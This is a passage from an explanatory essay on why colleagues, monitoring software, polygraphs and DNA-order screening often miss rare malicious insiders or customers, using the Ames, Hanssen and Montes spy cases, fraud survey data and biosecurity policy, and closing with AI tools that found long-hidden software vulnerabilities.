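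A flaw that its author has successfully hidden from both searches does not affect the estimate. The program in the first example could contain another 40 such flaws, and the estimate would still be 60. A different kind of search might reveal some of them, as a speed test revealed the xz backdoor, but only if it does not share the blind spot of the first two.

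## Why do colleagues and monitoring systems miss insiders?

An insider is someone an organisation has trusted with access. When one turns malicious, colleagues often notice something odd, but they explain it away or report it to somebody who does nothing. Alerts from monitoring systems may go unread, or the systems may flag so many innocent people that nobody can investigate them all. The best-documented cases come from espionage, where official investigators have reviewed decades of records. Such cases are rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats in national security organisations are "low-probability, high-consequence events".

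### Three spies

Aldrich Ames, a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, sold secrets to Moscow for more than eight years, although colleagues often mentioned him as a suspect, according to Deseret News' *CIA chief called too lenient in Ames case* (1994). He had paid cash for an expensive house, and in 1989 a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means, but the CIA was slow to follow up. Investigators eventually found about $1.3 million that he could not account for, and the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* reported that a Senate committee blamed a bureaucracy that was "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct".

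Robert Hanssen lasted much longer. He joined the FBI in 1976, began spying for the Soviet Union in November 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. The Soviets executed at least three of the people he betrayed. The main public account is DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), written by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog. It describes a long series of missed warnings:

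- In 1981 Hanssen's wife found him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence. He played it down to her and, by his own account, confessed to a priest, who told him that he need not turn himself in.
- In about 1987 he gave away sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. Colleagues decided that he could not be trusted with secrets and tried informally to limit what he saw. A supervisor heard about the incident, but nobody put it on record.
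- In 1990 his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He told a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed his concerns.
- In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers and then reported it himself, saying that he had found a security flaw. Nobody questioned what he had done.
- Between 1995 and 2000 FBI technicians found password-breaking software on his computer and reported it. The security manager accepted an innocent explanation, and nothing went into Hanssen's file.

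Several of these people noticed something and reported it, so the failure came afterwards. The FBI had no central office that collected doubts about its own agents, and apparently no one person ever knew about two of these clues. Unexplained cash might have come from an inheritance, and an agent who mishandled secrets might only have been careless, but somebody who knew about both would have had much better reason to investigate.

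In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as the spy it was looking for. It reportedly bought the evidence from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while working for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which analyses foreign armed forces for the US military. She was its leading expert on Cuba and won several awards. According to the US Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), a coworker reported her in April 1996. He knew that she opposed US policy towards Cuba, and thought it odd that she had left the Pentagon early during a crisis that February.

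Scott Carmichael, a DIA officer, interviewed Montes seven months later. Her answers satisfied him on every point and other witnesses confirmed them, so he could not substantiate the report. But he felt that she was hiding something, according to CNN (2016). Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban spy who had visited the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time. He checked which DIA employees had been there and found her name. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

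| Spy | Period of spying | What colleagues noticed | What became of it | What exposed the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, CIA | More than 8 years | Spending beyond his salary | A slow inquiry | Unexplained money |
| Hanssen, FBI | 21 years, with breaks | Cash, hacking, careless talk | Nobody connected the reports | Information from outside |
| Montes, DIA | More than 16 years | Her opinions and an early departure | An interview that cleared her | A travel record and the earlier report |

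The coworker's report about Montes led nowhere in 1996 because it was too vague to prove anything. It became useful in 2000, when Carmichael combined it with a second clue. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor similarly, when a strange measurement reminded him of an error he had dismissed weeks before. An organisation that records minor doubts therefore has a better chance of recognising when a later one matters, though it will also record many doubts about innocent people.

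### Looking in the wrong agency

The FBI noticed the damage Hanssen did. In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and the CIA lost nearly every important source in the Soviet Union. Ames had named the FBI's two best sources in June 1985, and Hanssen named them again that October. The FBI set up a six-person task force, but the FBI's records were so poor that the team could not work out which employees had known about those two sources. The team investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

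A second FBI study, in 1988, examined more than 50 failed operations and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause. This was only partly right, because each agency had a spy. The evidence left by Ames, the CIA spy, may have made it harder to see that someone else was also responsible.

After arresting Ames, the FBI put enormous resources into finding another spy, but it was convinced that this one also worked for the CIA. It settled on a CIA officer, found no conclusive evidence against him, and still asked the Justice Department whether it could prosecute him. Some senior FBI managers doubted that he was the spy, but they left the decision to the investigators. The FBI later cleared him. During the search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might work for the FBI.

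Adding investigators did not remove this shared blind spot because they all looked in the same place. The search for Montes began with a similar mistake. It was judged early on that the Cuban spy most likely worked for the CIA, and the FBI had still not reached the Defense Department on its list when Carmichael came forward.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan argue in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that organisations with carefully selected staff have good reasons to praise their employees' loyalty, and then come to believe that only other organisations have traitors. Diamond mines and casinos make this mistake less often, because they assume that some employees will steal.

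Hanssen could also monitor the FBI's search for him. In 1999 he found the secret investigation in the FBI's own computer system and decided to warn the Russians that the FBI was pursuing an innocent man. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), the head of the FBI's Cuba unit also told him about the Montes investigation, because he had known Hanssen for years and saw no reason not to.

### Where colleagues do better

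Fraud at work is much more common than espionage, and colleagues catch a good deal of it. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided about a third. Employees' tips therefore exposed about a quarter of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

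Even so, the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and so did the median fraud uncovered by a tip. Ordinary employees went undetected for a median of 8 months, managers for 14, and owners and executives for 23. Senior people can presumably overrule the checks on them, and their subordinates have more to lose by speaking up. A maintainer of an open-source project who turns malicious has a similar advantage.

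Fraud also leaves traces that espionage does not. Money goes missing, and an unpaid supplier will complain. A spy can copy a document and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing. The people Hanssen betrayed were in Soviet prisons and could not raise an alarm.

Like the record of planted code, the survey includes only frauds that somebody caught. If colleagues miss many frauds completely, the true share they expose is lower than a quarter. The examiners also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. One such sign is refusing to take vacations, which many honest people also do. The survey did not measure how often honest employees show these signs.

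### Why people keep quiet

Some watchers stay silent because they hope somebody else will speak, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Others doubt that speaking will achieve anything. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees against unfair treatment, surveyed them about reporting wrongdoing. They cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about the consequences for themselves. Fear of those consequences was still reasonable, since about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals.

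Whether people report a colleague also depends on what they have seen. Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies, who studied reporting for the Pentagon in 2003, found that supervisors and coworkers were willing to report behaviour with an obvious connection to security, such as giving secret documents to an outsider, but not personal problems such as heavy drinking. Their reluctance is humane, and most people who drink heavily are not spies. But colleagues hardly ever see a secret document change hands. They usually see something ambiguous, as they did in all three spy cases.

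The shooting at Fort Hood in Texas shows how an organisation can discourage reports even when the signs are clear. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people there. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody acted:

- Removing an officer was slow and caused a lot of trouble for anyone who tried, and the army was short of psychiatrists.
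- Detailed files stayed with each local unit, which destroyed them when an officer moved on.
- The evaluations that did follow an officer consisted mostly of yes-or-no answers, and supervisors felt pressure to make them favourable. Every one of Hasan's was positive.

A convenient way to report seems to help. In the fraud survey, fraud went undetected for a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal channel, compared with 17 months at those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines may also be better run in other ways, so the hotline probably doesn't explain the whole six-month difference. Many people don't use a hotline even when there is one. Whistleblowers who reported to somebody in person most often chose their direct supervisor, and Hanssen's brother-in-law also went to a supervisor. What happened next then depended on that one person.

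### Can more guards mean less security?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that hiring more guards for nuclear sites after September 11 could backfire because guards, unlike spare machine parts, know about each other and have intentions of their own. Engineers can make a machine safer by adding a second pump because the first runs the same way with or without it. The cases that Sagan and Bunn collected support some of the three dangers he described more strongly than others.

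The first danger is that an added guard may be an insider. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. She received death threats, and officials posted extra guards at her home. Some officials wanted Sikh guards to serve only on the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused to treat people differently because of their religion. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards murdered her. One was new, which fits Sagan's argument, but the other had protected her for years and was a favourite of hers, so a smaller force would still have included him.

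Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, so guards can't be assumed to be safe. To tell whether guards steal more often than other employees, we would also need to know what share of the staff they were.

Guards may also leave the work to each other. Fort Hood is a reasonable example. Many officers and an FBI-led counterterrorism team each had part of the evidence against Hasan, and each could leave the decision to someone else. But the army's procedures would also have discouraged a single officer in charge from acting, so the number of watchers was only part of the problem.

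The third danger is that managers who feel well protected will take more risks. This danger has the least support in these cases. Bunn and Sagan find it "remarkably widespread" for managers to believe that employees who have passed a background check pose no threat, and the FBI rechecked Hanssen's background only once in 25 years. But the FBI was overconfident because it trusted its selection of agents, not because it had extra guards.

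Bunn himself thought that Sagan's warning was useful but incomplete. There were no public data on how strong these effects are, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes. Suppose that a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. If each of N guards has a chance e, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^N, as with reviewers looking for a flaw. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, each added guard reduces everyone's e by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead reduced it by 15% or 5% of its current value. The formula then gives these chances of stopping the attack:

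| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ far more than six guards, and the people who run them evidently think the guards do some good. Under Bunn's assumptions, the gain from adding guards levels off, and adding more to a large force may make it slightly worse.

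More guards also make some protections possible. A site with enough people can require two of them to be present whenever one person alone could cause a disaster, and Russia requires three when guarding its nuclear weapons. Under Bunn's two-person rule, the extra people no longer have to notice that a colleague is malicious, because the colleague cannot do the worst damage alone. A larger force also makes a single traitor less dangerous. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers might decide the fight, whereas one among twenty probably would not.

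Sagan did not claim that sites should never hire more guards. Bunn accepted that hiring in a hurry could lower standards, and cited interviews suggesting that after 2001 some US nuclear plants had overworked their guards, checked recruits less carefully and held down pay. To settle the question, he suggested comparing guard forces of different sizes in the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already carry out. But guards know when these tests are happening, so the results will probably not show how much they shirk on an ordinary night.

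### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

An organisation that can't rely on colleagues to notice spies can test everybody. The polygraph, or lie detector, records signs such as breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Ames and Montes passed polygraph tests while spying, and Hanssen never took one. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division proposed testing agents at random, but their superiors refused, largely because they feared false alarms.

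In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, calculated what would happen if an organisation with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, gave everyone a polygraph test. The organisation can choose how suspicious a result has to be before a person fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
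| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the second, about one in 20 is, but most of the spies keep their jobs, and their employer may trust them more because they passed. These figures assume a test about as accurate as polygraphs are when police question people about a particular crime. The council thought general screening tests were almost certainly less accurate, since the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding.

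### Software that watches employees

Computer records of what employees do are usually better evidence than their pulse rate. The FBI's case system recorded every search. Hanssen made thousands of searches unrelated to his work, including many for his own name and address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. Federal rules required the FBI to check these records, but it rarely did unless somebody had already made an accusation. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that checking the records would have shown that Hanssen was worth investigating.

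Few innocent agents would repeatedly search a spy database for their own address, so a check for that would have raised few false alarms, though this is easier to say with hindsight. The FBI was slow to learn from the case. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that when the inspector general's auditors looked again that year, they found improvements in the security of the FBI's systems, but some were still incomplete.

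Newer software learns what each employee normally does and flags departures from it, such as logging in at night or copying many more files than usual, rather than flagging particular suspicious searches. Researchers need examples of malicious insiders to test such programs, but real organisations rarely share theirs. Many researchers therefore use artificial records generated by the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. These describe the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of employees at an invented company, including a few malicious insiders.

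In 2017 Tuor and colleagues tested a program on a version of these records with 4,000 employees and five malicious insiders. On average, the program rated the insiders' malicious activity as more suspicious than about 95.5% of everything it scored. If the scores were spread evenly among the staff, an analyst who started each morning with the most suspicious employee would still read about 180 files (4.5% of 4,000) before reaching an insider's.

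A test on real records had a similar result. Senator and colleagues reported in 2013 on a large company where about 5,500 people performed some 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A separate team secretly added traces of invented attacks. In the best results, the 50 most suspicious user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained 65 times as many planted cases as 50 chosen at random would have. But if only one user-day in 10,000 were malicious, the same 65-fold improvement would mean that 0.65% of the flagged days were malicious, and an analyst would have to examine about 150 to find one.

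Good results on artificial records are likely to overstate how well such software would work in a real office, for several reasons:

- Malicious insiders are too common in some versions. One widely used set has 70 of them among 1,000 employees, or 7%, which makes false alarms look much less serious than they would be.
- Invented employees are probably more predictable than real ones, who change projects, fall ill, and work all night before a deadline.
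- Researchers can read descriptions of the invented attacks before they build their programs. Nealon's search for the next Jia Tan had the same problem, because she chose her criteria to fit an attacker she already knew about.
- Everyone knows who the villains are. In a real company, records labelled as harmless may include a spy whom nobody has caught, and a program that learns from them will learn that his behaviour is normal.

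In the fraud survey, automated transaction monitoring was the first to detect no more than 5% of the frauds, far fewer than tips. But the frauds it detected had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. This may be because software catches the kinds of fraud that are easy to find early. Monitoring probably still helps, because a program can check every payment from the first day, while a colleague has to become suspicious first.

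### Deterrence and second checks

Counting the insiders a system catches leaves out the people it deters. Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had expected a serious risk of getting caught. He said having to disclose his finances would have deterred him most. As it was, he put much of the money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

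Hanssen blamed the FBI's poor security. He was a practised liar and the excuse suited him, but his behaviour partly supports it. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for spies. He claimed that he had stopped out of guilt, which the investigators doubted. In 1999, however, learning that the FBI was hunting for a spy helped to draw him back into spying. He could see that it was after the wrong man, so the search did not frighten him.

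Montes was more cautious. She told investigators that she had kept to subjects she could justify as part of her job, because she believed the DIA could trace what its employees looked up. Monitoring probably limited what she could give to Cuba, a benefit that detection rates don't measure, but it did not stop her from spying.

False alarms also do less harm if an alarm leads to a quiet second check instead of an accusation. Suppose the organisation in the polygraph example follows each failed test with a second, unrelated check, such as a comparison of the employee's income with their spending. If this check flags 90% of the spies and 5% of the innocent employees who get it, about 7 spies and 80 innocent employees remain under suspicion. The investigators have 87 people to look at closely instead of 1,606, and about one in 12 of them is a spy. The two spies who passed the polygraph are still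 undetected because they never get the second check.

The second check has to take little effort, because the organisation will run it on hundreds of innocent people for every few spies. It also has to be independent of the first. The FBI examined its CIA suspect repeatedly over several years, but the investigators already believed he was guilty, and his ambiguous behaviour strengthened their belief. Carmichael's check of the travel records took much less effort and worked better, because the list of visitors to Guantanamo did not depend on what anyone thought of Montes.

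## Does the screening of DNA orders catch a rare dangerous customer?

Public evidence suggests that screening DNA orders does not reliably catch a rare dangerous customer. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed test orders with 38 companies that make DNA, and 36 of them shipped material that should have prompted questions. The defenders in this case are the companies, and nearly all of them mean well. But each sees only its own orders, and a dangerous customer whom one company turns away can try another.

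### What the companies check

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, but it could also help someone build a pathogen.

Many companies therefore check both the order and the customer. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership between industry, universities and government, describes the process in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). The company compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also confirms the customer's identity, a step that large firms have to automate because they receive so many orders. If the order matches a dangerous sequence, the company should ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose and refuse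 the order if it can't verify one.

Most of this screening is voluntary. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, dates from 2009, and its members follow a common screening protocol. They have most of the world's capacity for making genes, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

Dangerous customers are extremely rare. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. AEI cites an estimate that about 30,000 people could make a pandemic virus, while the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts the number at about 100,000 in its summary of the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). Having the skill is very different from wanting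 to use it, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people want to.

Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have good reasons to order the pathogens' DNA, so even a perfect check of sequences would mostly flag honest people. Someone then has to decide whether each flagged customer is honest, and this customer check is weaker than the sequence check. Rebecca Mackelprang, EBRC's director for security programs, wrote in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (June 2025) that customer checks were not ready for outside assessment because they lacked clear standards, a way to test them, or both.

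### What it costs to question honest customers

Checking sequences is cheap, and IFP notes that free tools exist for it. Checking customers costs more because somebody may have to look up their publications, their employer and any sanctions against them. In a study IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so human review would add between 7% and 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and AI-assisted review would add less than 2%.

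These figures leave out the honest customers who get tired of answering questions and go to a competitor. A researcher who orders from three companies also has to pass three separate checks. A firm with strict checks loses business, while everyone benefits from preventing a pandemic. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that one volunteer is not enough. Firms that check are at a disadvantage as long as some others don't.

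A firm may also reasonably doubt that it will ever meet a dangerous customer. Roughly 200 companies make genes worldwide and there has been no known attack, so most firms could operate for decades without receiving a malicious order. Every alarm their staff saw would then be false, and the staff might stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson expected of people who watch for computer intruders.

### Thirty-six of thirty-eight

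Kevin Esvelt, the MIT professor whose team ran the test, described it to a US Senate committee in July 2024. According to his testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), the FBI had approved the test. The team ordered DNA of a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The person placing the orders used a false name, had no ties to research on that virus, and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the 38 firms shipped the DNA. Esvelt wrote in an article for the MIT Media Lab that the DNA was surprisingly easy to obtain, even from companies that check their customers' orders.

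Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) have since published the results in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Communications*, in January 2026. They argued that the law should cover more of the material that companies can sell freely today.

Neither the researchers nor the companies had broken any law. Esvelt told the senators that no law required the firms to check anything, and that the industry consortium had already asked Congress to regulate its members. He said the companies do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer, has said that "the vast majority" of firms are good actors but that some are not, according to ARI. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for compulsory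 screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation. Much of the industry therefore agrees that voluntary checks are not enough, whatever it thinks of this particular test.

The test has limits, and IFP calls the test's method "hotly debated". It recorded which firms shipped the order, but not why. A firm could have examined the order, correctly concluded that selling it was legal, and sent it. The customer also named a real organisation as their employer, which may have reassured some firms, although that organisation had no laboratory and so no obvious use for DNA. The test took place before the US government first tied research funding to screening, so some firms may have improved since.

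Even so, a typical firm in the test probably had less than a one in five chance of refusing this kind of order. If each firm had independently had a one in five chance, two or fewer refusals out of 38 would happen only about 1% of the time.

### When one alert watcher is not enough

When many people review the same program, one of them can protect everybody by noticing a flaw and reporting it. DNA companies each screen only their own orders, so if one refuses a customer and tells nobody, the others are no more likely to catch that customer.

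Suppose that each of the 38 firms had a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order, which is far better than they did in the test. At least one would almost certainly refuse, but the chance that all 38 would refuse is only 1.8% (0.9³⁸). Adding more firms of the same quality would reduce that chance further. Extra watchers help only if one firm's refusal leads to action that affects the rest, for example because the firm alerts the police.

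Reporting is unreliable too. Mackelprang reported anecdotal evidence that firms differ widely on which orders they should report. She advised firms to tell the FBI when they can't resolve their concerns and have reason to believe that the customer may break the law. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms about people who merely filled in a form badly. But a firm that sees only one ambiguous order may never have enough reason to report the customer, even if several other firms have doubts about the same person.

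The FBI had this problem with Robert Hanssen, when different people each held one clue and no central office collected them. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends a database of information about orders, so that somebody could spot a pattern no single company would see. IFP reports early efforts to build a clearinghouse for the industry. It also favours a shared credential, which would let researchers prove their legitimacy once for all companies. Honest customers would face fewer questions, and suspicious activity at several firms would be easier to connect. But the firms would have to share customer information with each other or an outside body, and some customers will want to keep their research secret.

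### Tests whose results are secret

EBRC set out to repeat this kind of test with the industry's help. In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, it planned to send companies orders in 2024 and 2025 from customers with more and less risky characteristics and see how they responded. This should reveal more than the MIT test did because it can distinguish failures to check the sequence from failures to check the customer or to follow up. In June 2025 Mackelprang wrote that early results would be available soon.

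The results have not been published. IFP's report discloses that its authors worked with EBRC on the study and have seen evidence from two other unpublished studies, from 2023 and 2024. They write that these studies confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate, and that the results are secret to avoid exposing particular weaknesses. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check the conclusion. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the EBRC study and campaigns for compulsory screening. They may well be right, since companies and governments took part in the studies and much of the industry also wants binding rules. But the public evidence is still mainly the MIT test.

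Secret stress tests are one of three ways to assess a firm that Mackelprang compares:

- In a proficiency test, an assessor sends the firm a set of sequences and marks its answers. This is easy to organise, but the firm knows that it is taking a test, so the result shows what it can do and not what it does on an ordinary day.
- An auditor can inspect everything, including how the firm keeps its records and protects its computers. But the auditor learns about past decisions only from those records, and firms may be reluctant to open them.
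- A stress test measures how the firm treats a real order. It is hard to set up, and a successful one may end with a report to the FBI, whose agents then waste time on an imaginary criminal.

EBRC wrote in January 2025 that firms had no means of measuring their own performance. NIST has since developed a standard set of test sequences, which helps with the first check but not the second. According to *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, guidance had also left most technical decisions to the companies, so their systems differed widely. Firms with different systems are less likely to share a blind spot, but a dangerous customer needs only one firm to accept the order, so the variety probably does more harm than good here.

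### Why 80 percent?

IFP argues that about 80% of companies have to screen both orders and customers before the risk falls meaningfully. It also argues that screening is still useful when one firm is careless, because someone who does not know which firms screen has to risk being reported and may decide not to try.

The argument rests on a model that the authors developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In it, a malicious customer may give up before ordering, find a firm that does not screen, get past one that does, or be refused and reported. A customer who is refused but not caught can try again. In this model, raising the share of firms that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once the share passes 50% or 60%.

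A simpler calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose that a customer picks firms at random and never gives up, that firms which screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, and that each refusal leads to the customer's arrest with probability r. If c is the share of firms that screen, an order succeeds with probability f = 1 − 0.9c. The customer's overall chance of success is

f / (f + (1 − f)r)

| Firms that screen | One refusal in ten leads to arrest | One refusal in two leads to arrest |
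|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% |

The last 20 points of coverage help more than the first 20, as IFP says, but there is no sudden improvement at 80%, which IFP calls a target rather than a threshold. The table also shows that the customer's chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. With 80% coverage, the customer still succeeds four times out of five if arrests are rare. If refusals never led to arrest, a customer who never gave up would always succeed eventually, whatever the coverage. Real people do give up, and scaring them off early may be the main benefit of screening, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

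IFP supports its case for deterrence with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because car thieves steal repeatedly, while someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals a hundred cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that has it (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so even low coverage puts habitual thieves at risk. IFP's own model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing, fits a biological attack better.

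Keeping dangerous customers uncertain about which companies screen also conflicts with openness. EBRC recommended a public list of companies that say they follow the government's screening rules, so that honest customers can choose them. IFP thinks such a list would also help dangerous customers. Nationwide laws avoid some of this conflict, because customers then have to assume that any firm in the country may screen.

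### Rules for some buyers

Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeated the 80% goal in November and set a target date of 2030. Much depends on governments, and no major producing country yet requires every company to screen.

The United States first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told scientists with federal research grants to buy DNA only from companies that declared that they screened orders. Nobody had to verify these declarations. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

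The new policy addresses several weaknesses that the tests exposed. Federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders with NIST-verified tools, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so one office could in principle see what several firms have noticed. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

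But the policy covers only buyers who receive federal money. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A malicious customer is also unlikely to seek federal funding. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that they don't have to, and that suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

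The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would close this gap by having the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither this bill nor a similar House bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was urging Congress to merge them and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

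Britain and the European Union were at a similar stage in June 2026, when IFP described their plans. The British government had made compulsory screening a priority, and the EU had included it in its proposed Biotech Act. New Zealand had also introduced legislation. A British analysis that IFP cites estimated that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of a man-made pandemic, which nobody can calculate from past cases because there are none.

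Even if all these rules pass, they may not reach 80% of companies. By IFP's count, 25% of the firms that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Full compliance in all three would cover 69% of firms. Without China it would cover only 36%, a level at which IFP's model finds little benefit. Firms that screen voluntarily elsewhere would raise these figures, and leading Chinese companies have already taken steps to improve their checks. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also spread abroad through trade. IFP spoke to one German company that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

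## What changes when the watchers are machines?

AI can read all the code that people never get round to reading, and since 2025 it has found thousands of accidental flaws in old and heavily reviewed software. We know much less about how well it recognises planted code, because most tests have used ordinary malware or artificial backdoors. AI also produces more code and more bug reports than maintainers can easily check, and attackers have the same tools.

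### Older than Heartbleed

OpenSSL had far more watchers after Heartbleed, including paid staff, and it underwent a security audit. In January 2026 the project announced twelve flaws, and an AI system made by the security company AISLE had found all of them. According to AISLE, some dated back to 1998, so they had remained in the code despite the extra scrutiny after Heartbleed. One flaw was of high severity, one moderate and ten low.

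AISLE sells this system, but OpenSSL's chief technical officer confirmed that the company had reported all twelve vulnerabilities. AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received an official number in 2025, which leaves only one for everyone else, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. AISLE's total reached 20 in April 2026, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

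Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found flaws of a similar age. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a computer remotely. It also describes one in FFmpeg, which nearly every major service that handles video relies on. The FFmpeg flaw began as a harmless oversight in 2003 and became a vulnerability when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Human reviewers and fuzzers missed it for the next 16 years.

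One advantage of a model is that it will read the dull files too. Carlini and colleagues had a model rate every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely the file was to contain interesting bugs. They then gave separate copies of the model one file each, starting with the highest ratings, and had a final copy check the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

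By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

In 2025, Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers had already discovered in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google said the flaw was "only known to threat actors", according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed it. Techzine reports that Google's analysts had seen signs of a planned attack but couldn't identify the flaw behind it until Big Sleep did. Having AI search for a flaw once analysts suspect an attack might also work for planted flaws.

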